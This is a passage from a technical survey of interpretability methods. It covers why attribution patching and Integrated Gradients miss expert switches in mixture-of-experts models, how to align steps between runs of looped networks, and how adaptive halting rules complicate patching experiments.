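The Mixtral results contain a similar discrepancy. A layer's routed sum adds up its experts' contributions, so patching every expert that either run selected should have the same effect as patching the whole sum. The reported effects on the same 128 facts are 0.490 and 0.457. Sampling error can't explain this small gap, so the two patches must have been calculated differently somewhere.

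## Why gradient estimates fail when experts switch

Every patch described so far requires its own run of the network, so searching over every component would take too many runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a dense language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts. Researchers therefore estimate the effects first and run only the patches that look important.

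The usual estimate is attribution patching, which treats the network's response to a patch as a straight line. Let $F$ be the output score, $a$ the base value of an activation and $a'$ its source value. Then

$$F(a') - F(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a F(a).$$

Running the network once on each input gives the two values, and one backward pass through the base run gives the gradients for all components.

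Gradient-based linear estimates can be inaccurate even in a dense network. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated with measured effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The two correlated weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. The estimates still recovered known subnetworks better overall than a slower search that used real patches. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways such estimates can miss an important component. The activation may start in a flat region of a function, where the gradient is close to zero although a large change would matter. A direct and an indirect effect may also nearly cancel, so that a small error in either one is large relative to their sum.

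More derivatives can reduce these errors. Let $f(t)$ be the score when the activation is a fraction $t$ of the way from its base value to its source value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the path into $K$ steps and use the first and second derivatives at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{f'(j/K)}{K} + \frac{f''(j/K)}{2K^2} \right].$$

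If the third derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, the error is at most $M/(6K^2)$, so doubling the number of steps cuts this bound to a quarter. On a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right person's name, five steps reduced the error for the five most important components from 18.1% to 3.0%. The correction helped less on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, where the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. But these are dense models, whose response to a patch is at least continuous.

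### A jump between two smooth pieces

Take again the layer in which expert A returns $a + b$, expert B returns $3a - b$, and the router picks A when $a + b$ is below 4. Let $b = 2.5$, and patch $a$ from 1 to 3. The output as a function of $a$ is

$$F(a) = \begin{cases} a + 2.5 & \text{if } a < 1.5 \\ 3a - 2.5 & \text{if } a \geq 1.5. \end{cases}$$

The output starts at 3.5, climbs towards 4, drops to 2 when the router switches to expert B, and then climbs to 6.5. Overall, the patch raises the output by 3.

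The slope is 1 before the switch and 3 after it, and neither value reflects the drop at the switch. Attribution patching multiplies the slope at $a = 1$ by the distance of 2 and predicts an effect of 2. The multi-step formula gives 4.4 with five steps and 5 with twenty. The true effect is 3, so more steps make the estimate worse here. The estimates converge on the total increase along the two smooth pieces, 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, which leaves out the drop of 2.

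Xu and colleagues prove the general version. If $f$ is smooth except for jumps at $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_J$, then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big[ f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-) \big],$$

where $\tau_j^-$ and $\tau_j^+$ are the points just before and just after a jump. As $K$ grows, the multi-step estimate approaches the integral, and the sum of the jumps stays outside it.

Attribution patching's estimate of 2 also equals the frozen-route effect, since A goes from 3.5 to 5.5. In general, a small enough change to the base run doesn't switch experts, so the gradient at the base run is the same whether the route is free or frozen. Attribution patching in a mixture-of-experts model therefore estimates the frozen-route effect, even if the researcher didn't freeze the route.

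Some switches don't make the gradient estimate wrong. With $b = 2$, the router switches at $a = 2$, where both experts return 4. The function's slope changes there but its value does not jump, so the slopes add up to 1 + 3 = 4, the correct free-route effect.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ties between router scores divide a layer's inputs into regions, one for each set of selected experts. The boundaries, where the selection switches, have zero volume, so a sample almost never lands on one, but any path between two regions must cross a boundary. Each region is convex, so a straight path at the router's input cannot leave a region and come back. A path that is straight further upstream can, because the layers in between bend it. There may therefore be jumps along the path between two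 runs even when both have the same route.

Tran Huu and colleagues also propose blending in experts whose scores are close to the threshold, which makes the layer continuous. Gradients could then reflect the switch, but only in the modified network, and a narrow blend would still require closely spaced samples.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

The same problem affects a popular method for dividing credit among inputs. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all inputs together along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$. The credit of input $i$ is

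$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, a sum over a few dozen to a few hundred points replaces the integral. The credits satisfy an identity called completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the whole change in the output if the function meets two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues state that it must be "differentiable almost everywhere", and a footnote adds that it must be continuous everywhere. Our layer meets the first condition, since it has a slope everywhere except at one point, but its output jumps at that point, so it fails the second. With 1 as the baseline and 3 as the input, Integrated Gradients gives $a$ a credit of 5 when the output changes by 3, an error of 2, or 67% of the change.

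We can add the jumps back if we know where they are. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends Integrated Gradients to models such as decision trees, to which the ordinary method cannot be applied because their output is constant between jumps. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that when the path crosses a threshold on a single feature, that feature receives the entire change in output across the threshold. In our example, the credit becomes 5 − 2 = 3. This is harder in a language model, because a decision tree lists its thresholds, each on one feature, while a router's threshold depends on many inputs at once and changes with everything earlier layers compute. A researcher would have to search each path for switches and evaluate the network on both sides of every one.

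Nguyen measured how much Integrated Gradients leaves unexplained in OLMoE. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset, in up to 16 tokens. For each generated token $t$, the path ran from all-zero embeddings to the real embeddings of the preceding text, and the score $f_t$ was the token's logit. The residual for an answer is

$$\frac{\sum_t \big| \sum_i A_i^{(t)} - (f_t(x) - f_t(x')) \big|}{\sum_t \big| f_t(x) - f_t(x') \big|}.$$

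The residual exceeds 100% when the error in the credits is larger than the change they should account for. When the routers selected experts afresh at each point on the path, the median residual over 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen instead froze the selection, using the experts chosen for the real input at every point, the median fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Freezing gave the lower residual on all 60 questions with 50 steps and on 57 of them with 200.

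This is good evidence that switching experts causes much of the residual, because both conditions use the same model and the same questions. Switching does not explain all of the residual, however. Some of the remaining 17% may come from using too few steps, and some from rounding, since OLMoE ran in a 16-bit number format. In smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, freezing also changed the residual substantially, but the residual did not settle at a low level.

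### The attribution contract

What a calculation holds fixed is one of five things that Nguyen asks researchers to specify. Together they form an "attribution contract". For the OLMoE experiment, they are:

- **The model score:** the logit of a generated token.
- **What is held fixed:** either nothing or the selection of experts.
- **The output to explain:** one token of the answer.
- **The generation process:** left to right, one token at a time.
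- **The features that can receive credit:** the prompt and the tokens generated so far.

We can hold tokens fixed as well as routes. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we ask what explains "noir". The tokens "Le chien est" help predict it, so they receive credit if they are eligible. If we hold them fixed, they stay in the run at their real values but are no longer part of the path, and the credit goes to the prompt, mainly to "black". In OLMoE's answers, generated tokens received 29% of the credit and the question received 25%. These figures explain the prediction of the next token given the text so far, so they don't show that the question mattered little. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. On average, only 56% of the top five stayed in the top five.

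Holding the route fixed similarly changes the question. The credits leave a smaller residual, but they account for a change along the frozen route. A low residual is therefore no reason to prefer frozen routing for explaining what the model does when it can reroute.

Credits with a high residual can still be useful for ranking inputs. Nguyen removed input tokens in order of their credit, with the experts reselected as usual, and compared the damage to removing them in random order. The credit ranking did better for 91% of the generated tokens. In a second test, which started without the tokens and restored them in order, it did better for 78%. The residual was only weakly correlated with success on either test (−0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is a weak test, though, because a method could do so and still misjudge which of two important tokens matters more.

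For comparison, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model. The attribution replays the order in which the model originally filled positions, so this discrete choice cannot change along the path. The base version's residual fell from 97% with one step to 26% with 128 and 18% with 256. The residual of a version trained to follow instructions reached 13% with 2,048 steps, despite small rises at 32 and 512. We would expect this if discrete choices that change along the path prevent the residual from shrinking. But Steerling-8B and OLMoE also differ in size, architecture and training data, and Nguyen compares only how their residuals change with more steps, so the frozen-route test on OLMoE is stronger evidence.

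### Predicting what a switch will do

Xu and colleagues try to predict the free-route effect by adding an estimate of the switches to an ordinary gradient estimate.

They made their edits at the last token of 158 multiple-choice questions. In each model, they chose three layers and replaced one selected expert in one, two or all three of them. The replaced expert had the highest, fourth-highest or lowest score of the eight selected, and its replacement was one of the 16 highest-scoring unselected experts. Each edited layer then recomputed its gate weights. They measured the change in the gap between the logit of the reference answer and that of its strongest competitor.

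To apply gradients to a replacement, they slid the output of each edited layer gradually from its original value to its edited value, letting later routers reselect experts at every sampled point. They then built a simplified model of the response, separately for each question:

1. Run the question unedited. Record the router logits and the outputs of the candidate experts, including unselected ones.
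2. Compute derivatives that predict how a change in each expert's contribution would affect later router logits and the final gap.
3. Apply the replacement, and use the derivatives to predict the router logits at the next routed layer.
4. Select experts there from the predicted logits, work out how the gate weights change, and carry the consequences on to the layers after it.
5. Add up the predicted effects on the final gap.

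Let $z_i$ be the original router logits at layer $i$, $d_i$ their predicted change, and $g_i$ the function that turns logits into gate weights, with zero for unselected experts. Write $g_i^I$ for the same function under the selection rule of the edited run, and $L_i$ for the derivative of $g_i$ at $z_i$. The recursion is

$$r_i = g_i^I(z_i + d_i) - g_i(z_i) - L_i d_i, \qquad d_j = \sum_{i<j} H_{ji} r_i, \qquad S = \sum_i R_i r_i.$$

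The remainder $r_i$ is the part of the change in gate weights that a linear approximation leaves out. The matrix $H_{ji}$ converts $r_i$ into changes in the logits of a later layer $j$, and $R_i$ converts $r_i$ into a change in the final gap.

Suppose a later router selects one expert and always gives it weight 1. Expert C has a logit of 2.0 and expert D has 1.8. If selected, C would add 0.5 to the final gap and D would add 0.9. If an edit raises D's logit by 0.3, the router switches to D and the gap grows by 0.4. The gradient estimate of this router's effect is zero, because a tiny increase in D's logit would leave C selected with weight 1.

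Xu and colleagues calculate $S$ twice, once with later layers free to select new experts and once with their original experts frozen. The final prediction is

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{K=1} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{frozen}},$$

where $\hat\Delta_{K=1}$ is the one-step estimate with first and second derivatives. Taking the difference keeps the smooth part of the response from being counted twice. They fit nothing to measured effects.

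The table gives the average error of each prediction on three sets of exam questions. HLE stands for Humanity's Last Exam. The "no change" column shows the error from predicting that every edit does nothing, which equals the average size of the effects.

| Model and questions | No change | Attribution patching | Five-step estimate | With response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.1223 | 0.0676 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 |
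| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0990 | 0.0557 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 |
| Qwen3.6, HLE | 0.0768 | 0.0357 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.3001 | 0.1478 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 |
| Gemma 4, SuperGPQA | 0.2264 | 0.0975 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 |
| Gemma 4, HLE | 0.2757 | 0.1031 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 |

The response model's error is 60% to 63% lower than the five-step estimate's on Qwen3.6 and 22% to 47% lower on Gemma 4. The smallest reduction, for Gemma 4 on HLE, is uncertain (0.0146, with a standard error of 0.0094).

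Better predictions also help to find the most influential edits. On 24 of the questions, each method picked the five most influential of 32 combined edits. On Qwen3.6, the five-step estimate found 63% of them and the response model found 79%. On Gemma 4, they found 78% and 83%, a difference about as large as its standard error. Adding up the measured effects of the individual replacements found 69% on Qwen3.6 and 77% on Gemma 4, so even exact results for single edits do not fully predict the effects of combinations.

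### Freezing the later experts

To check that expert switching caused the errors, Xu and colleagues compared the five-step estimate with the measured free-route and frozen-route effects of the same 32 combined edits.

| | Free route | Frozen experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6: error of five-step estimate | 0.0553 | 0.000249 |
| Qwen3.6: average size of effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 |
| Gemma 4: error of five-step estimate | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
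| Gemma 4: average size of effect | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |

Freezing the choice of experts makes the gradient estimate about 220 times more accurate on Qwen3.6 and 88 times more accurate on Gemma 4, while the average effect keeps 91.2% of its size on Qwen3.6 and 92.8% on Gemma 4. The estimate then also finds all of the five most influential edits on Qwen3.6 and 98% of them on Gemma 4. When the experts can still switch, taking twenty steps instead of five hardly helps. On a subset of eight edits per question, it reduced the error on Qwen3.6 only from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

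So switching causes nearly all of the prediction error but has little influence on the average size of an effect. Switching still matters for individual edits. On Qwen3.6, the free and frozen effects of the same edit differ on average by more than half the size of a typical effect. The averages can stay close because switching enlarges some effects and shrinks others. If two edits have frozen effects of 0.10 each and free effects of 0.16 and 0.04, the average is 0.10 either way, but each frozen effect is off by 0.06.

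In these experiments, the five-step gradient estimate predicts the free-route effect almost no better than an exact measurement of the frozen-route effect would. The estimate is off by 0.055 on Qwen3.6 and 0.122 on Gemma 4, while the exact frozen-route effect would be off by 0.058 and 0.123.

One reason switches do not produce larger effects may be that different sets of experts can give similar outputs. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compares the outputs of two expert sets on the same input in models made by merging other models. The new experts' outputs were almost unrelated to those of the experts they replaced, but the two sets' weighted sums of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The jumps can still be sizable, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by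 45% of that length.

### Precision, cost and when to run the patch

Xu and colleagues tested expert replacements at three layers of two models, and only at the final prompt token. An edit at an earlier token could also reroute every token after it, and a patch that copies an activation from another run may change the router logits more than a single replacement does. The response model uses expert outputs and derivatives from the unedited run, so it is likely to become less accurate as edits get larger.

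Numerical precision also affects the error. The main experiments used 32-bit numbers. In earlier runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the response model reduced the five-step error on MMLU-Pro only from 0.1281 to 0.1199 on Qwen3.6, and from 0.1631 to 0.1396 on Gemma 4. Rounding adds small jumps to the scores, and neither the derivatives nor the response model accounts for them.

The method also takes longer than the runs it replaces. Running all 32 edits on Qwen3.6 took 2.3 seconds per question. Predicting their effects took about 112 seconds, including 67 to build the response model and 44 to calculate the derivatives. Attribution patching is fast because a single backward pass covers every component, but this method loses that advantage by calculating second derivatives separately for each edit.

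Using the response model alone may require less computation because, once built, it can predict the effects of further edits for the same question without new derivatives. Used alone on Qwen3.6, it had an error of 0.0317 on MMLU-Pro, about half that of the five-step estimate. At the measured speeds, it would begin to save time after roughly 900 edits for one question. Xu and colleagues allowed more than 117,000 combinations of replacements across their three layers, so the model could save time in a full search.

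For dense models, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead run a small sample of real patches on a prompt and add the median error to the estimates for untested components. They use the remaining computing time for real patches of the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same total computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates. Adding the same correction to every untested component works when most errors have the same sign, which may not be true of expert switches because a jump can go in either direction.

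Gradients can still help a researcher decide which patches to run. Lasy and colleagues use the gradient of the routing margin, which is an expert's router logit minus the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts. The layer selects the expert when the margin is positive. Unlike the selection, the margin changes smoothly as the router's input crosses the threshold. A researcher could use the margin's gradient to estimate which patches will cause a switch, run those directly, and trust gradient estimates more for the others. This should work best at the first routed layer after the patch, because once one layer switches experts, the margins in later layers can jump too.

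## Matching steps between runs of different lengths

Suppose the source run of a looped network takes five steps and the base run takes three. A researcher who wants to copy the state after the source's second step has to decide where in the base run to put it. The base run also has a second step, but the network may be at a different stage of the computation by then. The same problem can arise for individual tokens. Under adaptive computation time, which *LT2* (2026) describes for looped transformers, each token has its own number of passes, and that number can change with the input.

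The definition of an interchange intervention matches steps only in a formal sense. Geiger and colleagues define the operation for models without cycles, so we first have to unroll the loop into numbered variables, one per step. The intervention then copies the value of $x_2$ from the source run into $x_2$ in the base run. The two count as the same variable only because we numbered the steps from the start of each run.

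### A loop that halves a number

Consider a loop that halves a number until it is below 1. Here is the number after each step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source run | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Base run | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | | |

After step two, the source run's value is 4 and the base run's is 1. If we copy the 4 into the base run at that point, the loop needs three more steps to get below 1, so the base run takes five steps instead of three.

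We could instead match the runs by how many steps they have left. The source has three steps left after step two, and the base has three left at the start. The patch then copies 4 onto 4 and changes nothing. So two researchers could copy the same value between the same two runs, and one could report that the state controls how long the loop runs while the other reports that it has no effect.

In both cases, the loop takes three more steps after the patch. More generally, let the source run take $T_s$ steps and the base run $T_b$. If we copy the source's state after step $t$ into the base run after step $u$, the patched run takes

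$$u + (T_s - t)$$

steps. When $u = t$, this is always $T_s$. When the two states have equally many steps left, it is always $T_b$. Both results hold for any deterministic loop in which later steps depend only on the copied state, so neither is evidence about how a particular loop works. To learn that, the researcher has to copy only part of the state, or study a loop that also reads something else on each pass, such as the original input.

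### Five alignment rules

A step alignment assigns a base step $u$ to each source step $t$. The table shows where each rule would put the source's 4, including two versions of the event rule.

| Rule | Base step | Value replaced | Length of patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the start | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Count from the end | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Fraction completed | 1 (rounded from 1.2) | 2 | 4 |
| Matching event: number first below 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
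| Matching event: number first at a quarter of its starting value | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Most similar state | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Counting from the start makes sense if each step does the same job in every run, as when a network always uses its first pass to find the subject of a question. But one extra step early in one run misaligns every later pair. The source run's last two states also have no counterpart in the shorter base run.

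Counting from the end suits work that always comes last, such as putting an answer into its final form. In this example, it leaves the source's first two states, 16 and 8, without a partner. Also, "steps left" refers to the base run before the patch, and the patch can change that number. One step was left after base step two, but if we put a 4 there, three are left. The number of steps left therefore can't serve as the index of a variable in a causal model, whereas a step's number from the start can, because it doesn't change when we intervene on the step.

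Matching by the fraction completed assumes that a longer run stretches every stage equally. Du and colleagues used a version of this rule for tokens when they spread source positions evenly over base positions. Matching by fraction is also standard in some studies of human movement, where the start of a movement is 0% and the end is 100%. *Separating timing, movement conditions and individual differences* (2016) reports that peaks in acceleration still fell at noticeably different times after this adjustment. Stages would be misaligned in the same way if a network used all its extra passes on one hard stage. Rounding also matches several source steps to one base step, as it does here with source steps 1 and 2, which both match base step 1.

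With a matching event, the researcher picks a recognizable event that happens in both runs and aligns the runs there. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) does this for token positions in prompts of different lengths. It labels stretches of text by role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. This works well when the roles are visible in the text. Inside a loop, the researcher may need a probe to detect an event, such as the first pass on which the answer is readable from the state, and the alignment is then only as accurate as the probe. The event may also be missing from one run or happen twice. As the table shows, two reasonable choices of event can give opposite results.

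Choosing the most similar state requires no theory of what the steps do, but it puts the patch where it changes the state least, which favors small effects. Two states can also be similar overall but differ in the feature that matters. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found that a looped transformer's states record whether the network has already used a piece of information, so copying in a later state could make the network skip that piece. Dynamic time warping extends the similarity rule to whole sequences by stretching one to fit the other while keeping its order. *Time-warped Trials* (2023) warns that this method can overfit noise.

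### Choosing a rule by its results

Suppose an explanation predicts one of four answers for each patch, and the network's answers are random. Under a rule fixed in advance, they agree with the explanation 25% of the time. If the researcher tries five base steps for each pair of inputs and keeps whichever agrees, agreement rises to $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%, assuming the five answers are independent. Choosing the best of five rules for the whole dataset inflates agreement less, but it still raises the false positive rate. If the five tests are independent and each has a 5% false positive rate, at least one will give a false positive about 23% of the time.

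Alignment by similarity can create a pattern even if nobody looks at the patching results. *Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyzes a well-known demonstration with images of pure noise. If we shift each image to the position where it best matches a portrait of Einstein and then average the shifted images, the average resembles the portrait. Without the shifts, the average would approach a blank image. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) studies the same effect when the matches between points are known and the fitting step has an exact solution. Similarly, a researcher who matches each run's steps to one reference run and then averages the states may find stages that exist only in the reference.

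Researchers can also choose the map from activations to an algorithm's variables to fit their results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports interchange intervention accuracy above 80% on randomly initialized models when the map can be nonlinear. Searching over step alignments gives researchers more freedom to fit their results.

Researchers can avoid choosing an alignment by testing an explanation that makes a prediction for every pair of steps. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to read a row of tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens and an end token. One candidate algorithm keeps a count that goes up while reading and down while responding. They picked the source step and the base step independently at random and copied the part of the state that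 should hold the count from the source run into the base run. If the base run is in its response phase and the copied count is 2, the network should produce two more response tokens and stop. They counted a patch as correct only if the network got every remaining response token and the end token right.

Accuracy fell as the difference between the two counts grew, so even here the choice of step pairs affects the score. A rule that paired steps with similar counts would probably have given the same network a higher score. The experiments also show that a flexible map can fail to distinguish between algorithms. When the same token served for both reading and responding, general linear maps gave accuracy above 95% in one type of recurrent network, both for the single count and for a different algorithm with two separate counts.

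If an explanation needs an alignment, the researcher can fit it on one part of the data and test it on another. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (2021) describes recordings from rat motor cortex in which researchers fitted a time alignment to some neurons and applied it to a neuron they had left out. Oscillations appeared in that neuron's activity, which suggests that the alignment had captured timing shared across cells. Similarly, one could fit a step alignment to some of a network's units and check it on others. Success would show that the units share timing, but not that matched steps perform the same computation, so the patches should still use new inputs.

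For short loops, one can also try every pairing of a source state with a base state and report all the results. In the halving example, the source run has five states before it ends and the base run has three, which makes 15 patches.

### Copying state between program runs

Software researchers had to match steps between runs long before anyone patched a looped transformer. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) copied variables from a failing run of a program into a passing run to find which values caused the failure. In the main example, the GCC compiler crashed on a short program containing "+1.0" but worked when those characters were removed.

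Zeller compared the two runs only at points where both had reached the same instruction through the same chain of function calls. For GCC, these points were the start of the program, a function in the middle, and the 95th call to a function just before the crash. Matching on a function call is an event rule, and picking the 95th call adds a count from the start.

At the middle point, the two memory states differed in 871 places. Copying about half of the differences made GCC stop with an error about inconsistent state, and copying the other half was no more useful. The search then tried smaller groups and, after 44 tests in total, had isolated a single node that represented an addition. The states just before the crash differed in 1,224 places, which 15 tests narrowed to one pointer. This pointer created a cycle that made the compiler recurse endlessly.

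Each test could pass, fail or be unresolved, and it was unresolved if its outcome had occurred in neither original run. Zeller gives this filter as one reason such crude copying works. Patching experiments on networks seldom have such a filter, because a network returns an answer even when its internal state makes no sense. Researchers could add one by marking a patch as unresolved if the loop reaches its maximum number of passes or the answer is not one the task allows.

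The method also had to match variables, since one run might have a list element that the other lacked. Matching variables is usually easy in a looped network because every pass updates a vector with the same entries.

### An index based on program structure

Matching steps by counting function calls fails when one run makes extra calls. *Efficient Program Execution Indexing* (Xin, Sumner and Zhang, 2008) gives the example of a program that reads from a file on each pass of a loop and once more after the loop. In the original run, the loop makes two passes, so there are three reads. If we force the loop to end immediately, only the read after the loop remains. Counting would match it to the first read of the original run, although it corresponds to the third.

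To match points between runs, an execution index identifies each point by the branches, loop passes and function calls that contain it. The software keeps a stack, adding an entry when the program enters one of these and removing it when the program leaves. A read on the loop's second pass has an index with two loop entries. The read after the loop has no loop entries in either run, so its occurrences in the two runs match.

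When a network has nested loops, matching steps by their overall count can pair the wrong steps. Suppose a language model loops several times for each token it generates, making five passes for the first token in the source run and three in the base run. The sixth pass overall is then the first pass for the second token in the source run, but the third pass for that token in the base run. Indexing steps by token, pass and layer prevents this mismatch.

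Within a single loop, however, the index only counts passes from the start. Xin and colleagues give the example of a program that reads one letter per pass and calls a different function for each letter. On the inputs "acb" and "ab", the index matches the pass that handles "c" in the first run to the pass that handles "b" in the second. The programmer can fix this by marking the reading step as an anchor, which makes the letter part of the index. Xin and colleagues think a machine cannot decide in general which steps correspond, because that depends on what the programmer has in mind.

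Even anchors did not help with parsers generated by yacc. Such a parser's progress shows up more in its data than in its code structure. Looped networks are similar, since every pass runs the same block, but their data is harder to read. Anchors are still a useful idea there, but the researcher has to find them in the activations.

*Identifying Execution Points for Dynamic Analyses* (Sumner and Zhang, 2013) surveys other ways to match points. One tool looks for a variable, such as a loop counter, that takes the same ordered values on successive passes in every run. A loop over a linked list may have no such variable, nor may a looped network that receives no step number. The noise level in a diffusion sampler is closer to being one.

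An execution index can also be too specific. If a program calls a function when condition $a$ or condition $b$ is true, the call gets a different index depending on which condition held. Naming activations by the route that led to them would cause the same problem in a mixture-of-experts model. The residual stream after layer 10 would have a different name for every combination of earlier experts, so it would have no match in most pairs of runs.

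### Behavior that neither run contained

Copying state can mislead even when the alignment is correct. *Comparative Causality* (Sumner and Zhang, 2013) describes a program that sets $y$ to 5 if $y > 1$ and $z < 6$, and otherwise adds 1 to $y$. The first run starts with $y = 1$ and $z = 3$ and prints 2. The second starts with $y = 2$ and $z = 6$ and prints 3. Neither run meets the condition, but if we copy $y = 2$ into the first run, the condition becomes true and the program prints 5. Copying both variables gives 3, so Zeller's method would also identify $z$ as a cause, although $z$ did not contribute to the original difference.

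Sumner and Zhang call it confounding when the patched run contains an operation or a data dependence that occurred in neither original run. The same thing happens when a patch makes a router pick an expert that neither run used. In Sumner and Zhang's tests on 15 real bugs, branches that occurred in neither original run caused errors in 11 of the explanations from an improved version of Zeller's method.

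Their remedy combines frozen and free routes. If both original runs took the same branch, the patched run must take it too. If they took different branches, the patched values determine which one it takes. If only one run reached the branch, the patched run follows that run. In the example, both runs failed the condition, so the program must add 1, and copying $y$ alone now gives 3.

They also require a copied set of values to work in both directions. Suppose a program sets $x$ to 3 if $x > y$ and then prints $x$. With $x = 5$ and $y = 3$ it prints 3, and with $x = 1$ and $y = 6$ it prints 1. Copying $x = 1$ into the first run makes it print 1, so $x$ seems to explain the whole difference. But copying $x = 5$ into the second run makes it print 5, not 3, so $y$ matters too. The same check is easy to do in a network by swapping the base and source runs and patching again.

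The new method found the root cause of 11 bugs, compared with 4 for the older one. This improvement can't be attributed to the branch rule alone, because the new method also tests in both directions and considers only variables that a separate analysis links to the failure.

In a looped network, the branches would be the routers' selections and the decisions to stop or continue. The researcher has to align the steps of the two runs before checking whether they took the same branch, so a bad alignment would force the wrong branches on the patched run. The patched run can also be longer than either original. For example, copying the source's starting value of 16 into the base run after step two of the halving loop gives a run of seven steps, and neither original has a sixth or seventh step to follow. The researcher must then leave the branches unforced from the sixth step on, or cut the run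 short.

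## Patching networks that decide how long to compute

When we copied 16 into the halving loop, the run took seven steps, although neither original run took more than five. A patch can likewise make a trained network with a halting rule stop earlier or later than before, because the rule uses the patched state. If the network stops early enough, the layer where the researcher planned to measure the effect never runs.

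### How networks choose their depth

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a way for a recurrent network to repeat its update several times before it moves on to the next input. After repetition $n$, a halting unit reads the state $s^n$ and outputs a number $h^n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops after $N$ repetitions, when these numbers add up to almost 1:

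$$h^n = \sigma(W_h s^n + b_h), \qquad N = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h^n \geq 1 - \epsilon\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h^n.$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. The network passes on a weighted average of its states and averages its outputs the same way. Each repetition before the last has weight $h^n$, and the last has weight $R$.

The averaging reduces the effect of a change in stopping time. Suppose three repetitions give outputs of 2, 4 and 10, with halting values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the output is 4.6. If a patch raises the second halting value to 0.69, the network stops after two repetitions and outputs 3.4. Just below 0.69, the third repetition still runs, but its weight is only about 0.01, so the output is 3.46. If the network returned only its last output, the result would jump from 10 to 4. A small weight doesn't guarantee a small jump,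 though. Graves found that networks trained with a different time penalty learned to produce very large vectors at a low-weight last step.

Looped transformers mostly run for a fixed number of loops or stop outright once they meet a halting rule. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, describe the usual learned rule. After loop $t$, a small gate reads the state and outputs $e_t$, the probability of stopping there if the network has not stopped already. With a threshold $\alpha$, the network stops after loop $d$:

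$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - e_j), \qquad d = \min\Big\{t : \sum_{s=1}^{t} q_s \geq \alpha\Big\}.$$

The network always stops when it reaches its maximum number of loops. Its design follows *PonderNet* (2021), but PonderNet randomly samples whether to stop after each step, so its patched and unpatched runs are comparable only if they share the same random draws.

This rule depends on more than the current state. Suppose the gate gives 0.05, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 over the four loops of a source run. The accumulated probability is 0.05, 0.24, 0.39 and 0.76, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the run stops after loop 4. In the base run, the gate gives 0.4 after loop 1. If we copy the source state into the base run after loop 2, the gate again gives 0.2, but the accumulated probability is now $1 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.52$, so the run stops after loop 2. The previous section's formula for the length of a patched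 run assumed that later steps depend only on the copied state, but here they also depend on the accumulated probability, which the patch does not copy.

Early-exit networks apply a similar test between ordinary layers. They may stop when one answer has a high enough probability, when the gap between the top two answers is large enough, or when the prediction stops changing. If a patch causes an exit before the layer where the researcher meant to measure its effect, the software should record a missing value, not an effect of zero.

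*Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes a transformer that decides separately for each token whether to apply a block. A router gives token $i$ a weight $r_i$, and only the $k$ tokens with the highest weights enter the block:

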